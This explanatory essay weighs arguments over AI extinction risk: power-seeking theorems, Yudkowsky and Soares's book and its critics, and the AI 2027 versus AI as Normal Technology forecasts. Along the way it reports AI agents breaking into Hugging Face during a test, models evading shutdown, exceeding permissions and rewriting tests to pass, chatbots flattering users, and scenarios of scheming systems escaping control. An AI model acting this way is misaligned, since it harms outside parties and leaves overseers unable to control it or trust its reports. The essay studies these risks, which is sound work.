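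LeCun called safety "just another engineering problem". He said that asking in 2023 how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe. He expected engineers to build the machines gradually, starting with systems much less intelligent than people, and to stop if they could not make them safe, as they had abandoned nuclear-powered cars. But he also said that the language models of the time were "intrinsically unsafe", that he expected better designs to replace them within five years, and that nobody knew whether his own solution worked because it had not been built. His confidence therefore depended on people switching to a different kind of AI. Language models still lead the field, with less than two years of his forecast left.

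Mitchell's best argument was that people see goals where there are none. The *New York Times* had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and lied to him about why it needed help. Mitchell found that a person had prompted the model throughout, suggested using a hired worker, and typed everything in. GPT-4 could not access the web. The story is a good reason to distrust anecdotes about scheming machines, but it shows only what one model could do in 2023. Mitchell also thought that society's many institutions and technologies would protect it against sudden shocks.

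Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Afterwards, 64% supported it and 36% opposed it, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a win for LeCun and Mitchell. The result means little, because the vote was unreliable. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that the voting system broke down at the end, that the organisers collected votes by email instead, and that nobody knows how many people answered. The first result on screen was 61% to 39%. Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but three percentage points is the net change, and many more people could have switched in both directions.

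The motion was ambiguous. An airliner would be deadly without maintenance, so whether it counts as a threat depends on whether one assumes it will be maintained. LeCun expected people to deal with the danger, while Bengio thought they would do so only if they first admitted it existed. The two sides' estimates of the risk were still far apart. Von Wendt, who supports the concerned, reports that Tegmark put the risk above 10%, while LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark took to be about one in 100 million.

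### Counting goals

In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, says the 2019 debaters should instead have discussed how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy in a particular environment, given what we believe about the agent's possible goals.

Suppose a machine can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We know nothing about its goal, so we give each of the four outcomes a random score between 0 and 1. Each is equally likely to score highest, so there is a three in four chance that the machine has to stay on to reach the best outcome. If staying on offered 99 outcomes instead of three, the chance would be 99 in 100, even though nobody gave the machine a goal of surviving.

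If the machine can choose among three random scores, its best one averages 0.75, whereas a single random score averages 0.5. Turner and colleagues (2021) measure power in much the same way, by averaging what an agent could achieve over many possible goals.

Their theorems extend the example to long series of choices with rewards along the way, using a *Markov decision process*, the kind of model behind Russell's coffee problem. They also do not need the scores to come from any particular distribution. Any four different scores can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest score goes to an outcome that requires staying on. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one branch of the future contains a copy of everything another offers, and more besides, then for any set of rewards, at least half of the ways of assigning them make the larger branch at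 least as good. Some of their results require a patient agent, one that cares almost as much about distant rewards as about immediate ones.

LeCun's safeguards can be added to the example as a penalty *c*, subtracted from the machine's score if it resists shutdown. The share of goals that still favour resisting is 3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4. A penalty of 0.25 reduces this share from 75% to about 50%, and a penalty of 0.5 reduces it to about 27%. A penalty of 1 removes the problem, because no outcome can be worth more than that. Any smaller penalty is less effective when the machine has more options. With 99 outcomes instead of three, a penalty of 0.5 still leaves 49% of goals in favour of resisting. LeCun is therefore right that a simple term in the objective can prevent the behaviour, and Russell is right to worry about what happens if the term is too small or does not cover the method the machine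 uses.

### From useful power to sought-after power

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not think power is one of them. In a draft of his argument, which a reader quotes in the comments under von Wendt's post, he imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are random. Sia leans towards certain kinds of choice, but only in the sense that she is more likely to make them than if she picked at random. Similarly, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but any given person is still very unlikely to say 500,000,000.

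Likewise, with four outcomes, staying on is the best choice for three goals in four, but each particular outcome is best for only one goal in four. With a million outcomes, it would be one in a million. If exterminating humanity is just one of many possible outcomes, a machine with random goals is unlikely to choose it. The concerned can reply that very different plans may share a step, such as making sure that nobody can interrupt them.

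Gallow also questions whether keeping options open would mean getting rid of people. A world with other decision-makers may force more choices on Sia than a world without them. A preference for choices that allow further choices is also not the same as a preference for survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if she lives. Playing gives her a chance of more choices, but also a one-in-six chance of death each time.

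Thorstad objects to inferring what agents will do from what would be useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He separates three claims that people often confuse. The first is that power would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue it. The third, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people work for money, but few steal on a grand scale and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The theorems of Turner and colleagues mostly support the first claim. They describe the best strategy for an agent whose rewards are already fixed, so they don't show how much weight a real agent would give to the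 harm it caused.

Christian Tarsney, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, is more sympathetic to the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. He defends it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), using a more general setting than Turner's. His agents face a tree of choices and chance events and maximise *expected utility*, which means they score each final outcome, weight the scores by probability and choose the option with the highest total. The random process that generates the scores must not favour one outcome over another or rule out any pattern of scores in advance. Tarsney concludes that the claim has some truth but may not predict much, because we often cannot say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants.

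Saying that an agent will "seek power" does not always tell us which option it will choose. In an invented example with ten possible outcomes, option A lets the agent choose between two of them. Option B is a coin toss: on heads the agent can choose any of the ten, and on tails it gets one of the ten at random. A fussy agent cares about only one outcome. It should choose B unless its favourite is one of the two in option A, so four out of five fussy agents prefer B. An easygoing agent dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the other nine. It should always choose A, which guarantees an outcome it likes.

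If a third option lets the agent choose any of the ten for certain, no agent can do better, whatever it wants. This is why Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This suggests that critics may be right about today's AI systems, whose power is limited, but wrong about the ones that would matter most. Decades of good behaviour by weaker systems would therefore be less reassuring than they seem.

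### Trained goals are not random

The most serious objection to using the theorems as a forecast is that all these calculations treat an agent's goal as a random draw, and developers do not choose goals at random. They select the training data, reward some kinds of behaviour and test the result before release. One commenter under von Wendt's post calls the assumption a "random potshot" and says people would not want to take one and could not if they tried. If training reliably produces systems that accept shutdown, it does not matter that most *possible* goals favour staying on.

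Thorstad adds that small errors in training are not enough for catastrophe. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To be dangerous in the way the argument requires, a system would have to care far too little about the harm of taking power from people, or care so much about something else that it outweighed that harm. Russell once imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer quickly and gave everyone tumours so that it could test treatments. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, a language model he considered far from the best available, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That counts against the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally. But it shows only what the model says, and as von Wendt points out, a machine could know exactly what people meant and still act on something else. People know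 that the sex drive evolved for reproduction, and they use contraception anyway.

The best reply to the objection is to drop the assumption that an agent's goal is drawn at random. Developers train agents to get things done, and almost everything that people would pay an agent to do requires it to be running and is easier with more money, computing power or information. Russell's coffee machine, for example, has exactly the goal its maker wanted. In the four-outcome example, a developer who trained the machine to pursue one of the three outcomes on the "on" side would raise the chance that its goal favours staying on from 75% to 100%. Unless developers also teach the machine to accept shutdown, selecting for usefulness makes it more likely to favour staying on than a random choice of goal would. The question is then whether the machine would still accept shutdown when that conflicts with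 finishing the job. Tarsney similarly argues that it may be hard to be confident before deployment that training has removed an agent's default tendencies, though he is unsure how hard alignment will be.

Critics can answer that developers have a strong reason to teach the second lesson well, since customers want agents that stop when told to. The main question in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is whether training nevertheless produces goals that nobody intended. The models of 2025 and 2026 suggest that training teaches both lessons, but imperfectly. Most of the time, these models understand what people want and do it. In some tests, however, they have evaded shutdown, exceeded their permissions or cheated on the scoring, usually to complete a task. Many of these tests were artificial, and they are better evidence that models will remove an obstacle than that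 they will seek lasting power.

### What the Hugging Face incident says about goals

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

To the concerned, this looks like Russell's coffee machine. The agents broke into a real company as a means to an end, though their developers had not asked them to. They did not need to hate anyone or want to dominate. The concerned also see here an answer to LeCun's question about why anyone would build a car without brakes, because a leading laboratory meant to keep its agents inside the test and failed.

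Critics can argue that the same motive, finding out how a test is scored, is narrow and ends with the test, much as the coffee machine loses its reason to protect itself once the coffee has arrived. The agents were also being tested on hacking, so hacking the wrong target may reflect poor boundaries more than a general tendency to gain power. The incident is evidence that agents will sometimes pursue access nobody gave them, but it is weak evidence for Thorstad's third claim, that they would go as far as disempowering humanity.

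The two sides could turn part of this disagreement into a forecast. They could give agents long tasks in unfamiliar settings, tell them to stop halfway through, and measure how often they comply. If more capable agents evaded the order less often, that would support LeCun's view that engineers can correct these faults as they go, while more frequent evasion would support Russell's view. Tarsney's result suggests paying most attention to cases where an agent could prevent all further interference.

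The rest of the dispute is about words. By "seeking power" LeCun means something like the drive that makes baboons and chimpanzees compete for rank, and he is probably right that nobody will build that into a machine by accident. Russell means any behaviour that stops people from interfering with a machine's task. A robot that blocked access to its off switch so it could keep making coffee would be seeking power in Russell's sense but not in LeCun's. METR's word "motive" raises a similar problem. The agents might have wanted to understand the scorer, to get a high score or to finish whatever task they had, and all three descriptions could fit the same record of what they did. A good next test would be to give the agents a job with no scorer, because the three descriptions lead to different predictions about what they would do there.

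## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and its critics

Russell's coffee problem assumed that a maker can choose a machine's goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that anyone knows how to do this for an advanced AI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. They want an international treaty to stop all research that could lead to one. Some of the book's most careful critics also worry about AI. They accept that superintelligence would be dangerous but not that it would almost certainly kill everyone.

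### The argument of the book

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so they can look up why it does what it does. Modern AI models are trained instead. Engineers set up a network of billions of numbers, feed it text or tasks, and use a procedure called *gradient descent* to adjust each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the network's score. The result works, but nobody can work out its behaviour by reading the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security site Lawfare, Jakub Kraus (2025) relays their comparison with parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

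Training rewards behaviour, and very different goals can produce the same behaviour. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, illustrates this with squirrels. A squirrel that understood winter could hoard nuts as part of a plan to survive until spring and breed. Real squirrels can't make such plans. They hoard because ancestors with an urge to hoard survived more winters, and in some studies they lose more than 70% of the nuts they hide. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to produce similarly crude urges, because it strengthens whatever improves the score soonest.

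Even an AI that makes plans might pursue the wrong goal, because its training data can fit more than one. Suppose people rate a chatbot's answers and its developer hopes it will learn to help them. The goals "do what helps the user" and "do what makes the user press thumbs-up" both fit the ratings. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's models have learned something closer to the second, which would explain why some flatter even users who are losing touch with reality.

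A small error of this kind could give a much more capable system very strange goals. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a chatbot called Mink, trained to keep people chatting. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink puts people in cages and makes them chat happily all day. With one small complication, it prefers artificial partners to human ones. With another, it finds strings of nonsense more satisfying than any conversation. Although Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know which strange goal a real system would have, they claim that people are not the most efficient means to almost any such goal, that a superintelligence would gather power whatever it wanted, and that humanity would die as a side effect.

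The last step in the argument is that nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Developers can safely test a method only on systems too weak to defeat humanity, but the method then has to work on the first system strong enough to defeat it.

### What the comparison with evolution supports

The book uses human evolution as its main example of how training can produce goals that differ from what it selected for. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, yet people use contraception and artificial sweeteners. Sweetness used to be a good sign of nutritious food, and a liking for sugar was much easier to evolve than a concept of nutrition. Now that people manufacture their food, the tastiest things they can eat are often bad for them.

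An obvious objection is that many people still want children. *A lot of people want kids*, in the book's supplement, answers that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. For example, sperm banks pay their donors, whereas men who wanted above all to spread their genes would pay the banks. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks humans ended up with the goal evolution selected for. But much of what people want, including food, sex, status and children, is easy to connect with what helped their ancestors reproduce. If AI systems' goals were that close to their training targets, they would be wrong but not completely alien.

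Critics who prove that evolution is a poor model of AI training still have to address part of the argument that doesn't depend on evolution. One contributor to *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, a LessWrong forum discussion, points out that a model trained on some reward will not necessarily have the goal of maximising that reward, or even know what the reward is. The game-playing agent that ran to the coin's old position shows the same thing on a small scale.

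The comparison with evolution is a weaker guide to how large the error will be. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, grants that it is informative in some ways but of limited value, and thinks the most basic difference is that evolution was not trying to do anything. As Kraus puts it, no engineer could pause evolution, check its progress, add clever test cases and make changes. Dog breeding may be a closer comparison, because breeders look at each litter and choose the animals with the temperament they want, which has produced many reliably friendly dogs. However, a dog cannot work out what the breeder is looking for and pretend to have it. If the animals were cleverer than the breeder, she might end up choosing the ones that were best at pretending.

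Evolution also had to store its results in a small space. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes. Meta's 2024 language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at two bytes each take up more than a thousand times as much space. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that this difference makes training less likely to produce honest systems. Because evolution had only a few genes to use, they say, it could most easily produce an animal that looked like a good friend by producing one that was a good friend. Gradient descent can store a huge number of separate patterns, including ones for when lying is useful.

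A critic can use the same fact to reach the opposite conclusion. Evolution gave humans a liking for sugar because the genome had no room for a guide to nutrition, whereas developers can show a network billions of examples of what they want, including the exceptions. A network's extra room makes both careful lying and a detailed grasp of human values easier to learn, so we can't tell from it which one training will favour.

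Language models also learn from human writing. In *More Was Possible*, her review for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier says this counts against the idea that their values must be alien. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk, and can predict kindness without being kind. They are right that prediction alone does not make a system kind, but developers then train the model to behave like a helpful assistant. A model that already has a detailed picture of decent people may need only a small change to act like them. If so, human text makes it easier for training to reach the intended goal, but does not guarantee that it will.

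### The counting argument

So far the argument shows that training *could* produce the wrong goal. To show that it probably will, some of the concerned count the possible goals. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form: if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. For AI, Y is the goal the developers intended, and X is any other goal that would have earned the same score in training. Training data cover only some situations, so goals that differ only in other situations fit the data equally well. A great many goals fit, and only a few are what the developers had in mind.

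Carlsmith discussed a similar counting argument in a later report about scheming, the danger he had raised with Garfinkel. A schemer could want almost anything, because almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to behave well while people are watching. Systems that are not scheming have a narrower range of goals.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise, or do well on examples they have not seen. Suppose a network has learned to label every cat and dog in its training pictures correctly, and we give it 20 new pictures. Rules that fit the training pictures could label the new ones in any of 2²⁰, or about a million, ways. Only one of these is entirely right, and only 211, about one in 5,000, have at least 18 correct answers. If training picked at random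 among the rules that fit the data, the network would do no better on new pictures than a coin toss. Real networks do far better, so training does not pick at random.

They also criticise the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to prefer one. The probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities, even if we learn nothing new about the AI. The intended goal gets 50% if we divide them into "has the intended goal" and "does not", but 0.1% if we list 999 different ways of not having it.

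This refutes any version of the argument that gives every goal the same probability. Carlsmith preferred a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously until somebody explains why training would avoid it. That version isn't refuted, but it can't support near certainty.

A better calculation weights each goal by how strongly training favours it. Suppose 1,001 goals fit the data, one of which is the intended one. With equal weights, its chance is about 0.1%. If training favours it 10,000 times as strongly as each of the others, its chance is 10,000/11,000, or 91%. But if one of the others is "get a thumbs-up", and training favours it as strongly as the intended goal, the intended goal's chance falls to 10,000/20,999, or 48%, with the remaining 999 goals having little effect. By this reasoning, Yudkowsky and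 Soares's chatbot that wants approval is a much more serious worry than Mink and its strings of nonsense, unless training also favours strange goals.

Belrose and Pope's comparison with generalisation also has a weakness. The 20 new pictures come from the same kind of source as the training pictures, while the concerned are worried about situations very unlike training, especially ones where an AI could win a conflict with people. The coin-collecting agent also played new levels well until the coin moved. Networks generalise partly because researchers spent years looking for methods that made them do so and testing each one on examples kept out of training, but nobody can keep back an example of an AI that is able to take over the world.

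### Measuring what training favours

Researchers can measure some of these weights by creating situations in which two goals lead to different behaviour, as moving the coin does. The researchers who ran that experiment also varied how often the coin moved during training, and the more often it moved, the less often the agent ran past it. Developers can therefore make an unintended goal less likely by training on cases that separate it from the intended one. But they have to think of the unintended goal first and be able to build the cases.

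Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that language models often learn goals close to the score itself. In the feedback experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, systems became more convincing but no more accurate. A commenter under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms's reply to Collier, says that recent versions of Anthropic's Claude rewrote tests to cheat at coding, and that OpenAI's o3 rewrote an accidentally impossible evaluation so that it could pass. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also fit this pattern, because they appeared to be interested in the scorer.

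These results count against the view that training produces the intended goal by default. They also weaken the claim that the resulting goal will be alien, because wanting a good score is a mistake that a sensible person would have predicted. The evidence has a large gap, because none of these tests can measure a goal that affects behaviour only when a system has a real chance of taking power. Nobody has used the results to derive anything like the 10,000-to-one ratio in the example above.

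### Only one try

Yudkowsky defends the last step of the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). One of his examples is Viking 1, which NASA landed on Mars in the 1970s. Its engineers knew that nobody could go and repair it, so they designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so Viking 1 could not receive a fix, and NASA lost contact with it permanently. Yudkowsky argues that a method of correcting errors can itself fail, leaving the project as hard to reach as ever.

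Collier thinks the book's argument depends on AI improving in a sudden jump. If progress is continuous, she argues, people will have more than one try, because they can learn from systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. She complains that the book spends only two sentences on a fast takeoff and never defends the idea. The review *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* similarly finds that Yudkowsky and Soares have adopted a broader framework but still sound as if they expect a sudden leap.

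Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. In his reply, Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. Experience with earlier spacecraft would help people deflect it, but they would still have only one chance. Likewise, people might learn a lot from a weak AI that tries to take over and fails, but they would still have no experience with one that could succeed. Harms also points out that the book allows for thousands of superhuman AIs instead of one.

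Collier then withdrew her strongest wording about an intelligence explosion but kept her objection. In the book's fictional scenario, engineers leave an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to escape their control. Collier argued that if Sable is radically different from earlier models, the book should explain why we should expect such a jump. If it is only somewhat better at things that earlier models already tried, what developers learned from those models should help them contain it. A commenter replied that earlier versions of Sable might well have had the same thoughts without being clever enough to act on them.

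Yudkowsky is right that a slow disaster can be just as permanent as a fast one. But having only one try does not mean that the try will fail. Viking 1, his own example, landed safely and worked for six years before the bad update. He answers that NASA understood the relevant physics, whereas AI developers are more like alchemists with recipes that work for reasons they do not understand. He adds that an AI may be able to tell when it is safe to misbehave, so its good behavior when little is at stake may not show that it can be trusted when much more is.

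A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay says that the real disagreement is over how much lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, and that this is a question of quantities, which the essay does not supply. If a superintelligence could go fatally wrong in ten independent ways, and work on weaker systems gave developers a 70% chance of finding and fixing each one, they would have about a 3% chance of fixing all ten. With a 90% chance for each, that would rise to 35%, and with 99% it would be 90%. Yudkowsky's confidence would make sense if the chance of fixing each problem were 70% but not if it were 99%, and nobody has measured the actual chance.

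The evolutionary case for a sudden jump is also weaker than it looks. Kraus suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of how human intelligence pulled ahead of chimpanzee intelligence after our brains grew several times larger. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that this happened for reasons specific to evolution. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die, leaving only a slight change in the balance of genes. Language and culture allowed humans to keep what earlier generations had learned, so knowledge could build up much faster. AI training already keeps what it learns, so it has no similar loss to fix. Some other breakthrough could still cause a jump.

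### The three questions Kraus leaves open

Kraus thinks the case for doom depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system.

On the first question, the book compares alignment to work on space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, where small mistakes have severe consequences. When critics say that people have managed nuclear weapons, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that these weapons don't copy themselves, improve themselves or outthink humanity. Kraus replies that nuclear weapons were developed from lethal explosives, while the precursors of superintelligence so far have mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants. We can't determine how hard alignment is from either comparison.

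His best reason for optimism is that AI systems could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are right. The first reply assumes that no system will be both useful enough to help and weak enough to be safe. Kraus considers such a system hard to rule out, and developers will discover as they go whether one is possible. The second reply is stronger, because a system trained to please its judges would produce plausible but wrong solutions. Even so, people can often check work they could not have done themselves. For example, they could hide a known fault in a model and see whether an AI's proposed method finds it.

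On the second question, Kraus argues that intelligence is not the same as power. Developers could watch for warning signs, protect their models from theft and use other AI systems to read everything a powerful one writes. By the time a superintelligence exists, billions of competent AI agents might also stand in its way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side either, and that the agents might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. The second question then depends on the first, because the agents would be useful guards only if people could align them reasonably well. Collier adds that no particular level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because how much an AI needs depends on how people and other AI systems respond. She also thinks the biological engineering in MIRI's stories might fail for lack of real experiments.

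On the third question, Kraus finds Sable's world hard to believe. In it, AI developers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful regulations, and nobody suspects an AI when a plague breaks out. He expects lost jobs, scams and smaller disasters to alarm people long before then. The supplement answers that "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks", which Kraus says would take a book of its own to establish. Soares and Carlsmith had the same disagreement when they discussed Covid-19 and Chernobyl, and *If Anyone Builds It* offers little new evidence on it.

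### From danger to near certainty

Collier says she would agree with a book arguing that superintelligence carried an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. She objects that Yudkowsky and Soares try to show that nothing anyone plans to do could work. She notes that the blogger Scott Alexander recommends the book to general readers even though he is much less sure of its main claim. Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe below 25%. He finds the basic case for danger simple, since developers cannot reliably give AI systems goals and the systems are quickly getting smarter. But he cannot find a good argument for the rest of the book's case. In the book's scenario, Sable becomes dangerous through an invented technique that makes it much smarter when it runs on more chips at once. Alexander says that if Yudkowsky and Soares think something like that is likely, they should defend it, because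 it is where they disagree with more moderate people.

The gap matters because near certainty is hard to justify. Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Suppose that would require alignment to fail, the AI to win, and people to fail to prevent it beforehand. Even if the three steps shared a cause and always happened together, each would need a probability of at least 99.5%. Someone who gave each step 80% and treated them as independent would get 51%, which is still horrifying but would not justify the book's title.

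Harms says that he and some others at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky and that allies have plenty of room to disagree. The difference still affects what people should do. Yudkowsky and Soares want it to be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. If extinction is nearly certain without a halt, that restriction is a small sacrifice, and most other safety work is a distraction. If the risk is 20%, a halt might still be worthwhile, but so might better testing, tighter security and research on present models, and people would have to weigh the drawbacks of each. Kraus reminds critics that they have not won the argument either, since even a small chance of extinction may be too high.

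### Alien motives and testable claims

Another criticism of *If Anyone Builds It* is that its central claim can't be tested. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that the book relies on an extended metaphor and offers no theory that data could prove wrong. The criticism has some merit, since Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the AI's goals will be strange but don't say what they will be, and they expect the decisive failure to come when it is too late to learn from it. But they also make some claims that experiments can examine, such as the claim that training on human approval teaches systems to seek approval instead of being helpful.

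Some of the remaining dispute is conceptual. In 2023 Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, tried to break up Roose's marriage and sounded angry when it failed. Yudkowsky and Soares use Sydney as an example of an AI turning out alien. Collier thinks it acted something like a jealous ex-girlfriend, which is unpleasant but very human. Harms doubts that Sydney was jealous, or that it makes sense to call it an agent at all. All three views fit the same transcript. By "alien" Collier means behaviour that people can't understand, while Harms is talking about whatever inside the machine produced the behaviour. Belrose and Pope go further and, much like Rajcic and Søgaard, doubt that an AI has a real goal separate from its behaviour. Even if it doesn't, we can still ask how it would behave in situations it has never encountered.

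The answer to that question is a forecast, and developers could test part of it. They could take the safety methods that work on one generation of models and apply them unchanged to the next, in simulations that give the models progressively better chances to seize control. If the methods kept working, that would support Collier's view that lessons carry over. If each generation found new ways around them, that would support Yudkowsky's view. He would still say that a capable enough model might recognise the simulation and behave safely until it had a real chance to seize control. The test would therefore need models that cannot tell a simulation from reality, or a way to examine their internals to find out whether they can.

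## AI 2027 against AI as Normal Technology

Collier complained that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on a sudden jump in AI capability without defending that assumption. Two teams had already published opposing forecasts about such a jump, twelve days apart, in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves much faster than people can follow. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. The speed of change matters for extinction risk because slow change gives people time to notice and correct mistakes.

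### From capability to control

In *AI 2027*, AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027, and each generation helps to build a better one. By 2028 they do most intellectual work, the United States and China are in an arms race, and the systems show signs of having their own goals. In one of the two endings, American decision-makers see evidence that their best system is misaligned but keep using it because they fear China will catch up. The scenario moves from capable AI to automated research, then to superintelligence, and finally to loss of control, because people can no longer check the AI's work and are afraid to stop it.

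Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the writers wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. A story that detailed was never likely to come true in full, so a wrong date would not refute the mechanism it describes.

Narayanan and Kapoor's chain is slower because it passes through more people. They separate the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and its adoption. In Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, language models are an example of an invention and AI code editors of a product. Adoption starts when individuals use such tools to make simple apps, and goes much further once people have adapted to what the tools can do. A better model speeds up only the invention. If a laboratory trained a model that read X-rays better than any doctor, people would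 still have to build it into hospital software, test it on patients, persuade regulators and decide who pays when it is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to trail capability by decades in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

### Power as the thing to govern

*AI as Normal Technology* calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to ask how much power a system has, meaning how much it can change in the world. A chess program can beat every human and still have no power beyond the chessboard, while a crude program that can shut off a city's water has a great deal. Nobody knows how to limit intelligence, but people can list a system's permissions, bank accounts and machines, and can take them away. On this view, the argument that AI could cause extinction leaves out a necessary premise, that people will give a capable system enough power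 to defeat them or fail to stop it from taking that power.

The concerned can reply that competition will make the premise true, as Kulveit and colleagues argue about economies and Tegmark about companies and armies. If one trading firm stops having a person approve every order and trades a hundred times faster, its rival will lose customers until it does the same, even if neither firm wanted to give up control. AI companies may already be an example. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) collect figures the companies have published about themselves. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

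Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer for ordinary industries. A firm that hands over control too early will lose money when the system fails, and a law that binds every firm removes the advantage of going first. The answer works less well between states, which have no common government, or inside AI companies, where outsiders cannot easily see how much authority people have handed over. It is also weaker because a system can take power that nobody gave it, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did when they obtained internet access without authorisation. So power may be easier to limit than intelligence, but the limits are weakest where advanced AI will appear first.

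### What the two sides agreed on

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, another *AI 2027* writer. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought them together and wrote the first draft. The statement has eleven points. Much of it relies on the concept of "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and cheaper.

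| Point | What they all accept | Where they still differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology | The *AI 2027* writers think it may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI |
| 2 | Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory alone, because it needs feedback from the real world |
| 3 | AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How far a high score is from useful work |
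| 4 | AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not exist before then | The *AI 2027* writers expect fixes for such failures, probably within ten years, and the other two expect them to take much longer |
| 5 | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| 6 | Alignment is unsolved, and people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would still work on superhuman AI |
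| 7 | Today's AI must not control critical systems | The *AI 2027* writers might hand over important decisions once someone had rigorously shown a system to be safe |
| 8 | Developers should be transparent and submit to independent audits | None stated |
| 9 | Governments need their own technical experts | None stated |
| 10 | It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy | None stated |
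| 11 | A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | The *AI 2027* writers expect an explosion, and the other two expect outside bottlenecks to prevent one |

The two sides agree on the first point more than they seem to. When AI automates one part of a job, people move to the parts it can't do, and those parts then limit how fast the work gets done. A commenter under the statement asked what would happen if AI did 60% to 70% of the tasks in AI research but people still had to supply the original ideas. If AI did 70% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 3.3 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration in *AI 2027* therefore depends on automating the last few tasks, and both sides can expect roughly the same events until AI can do them.

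Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 trying to find sharper disagreements about the near future, and were surprised that they could not.

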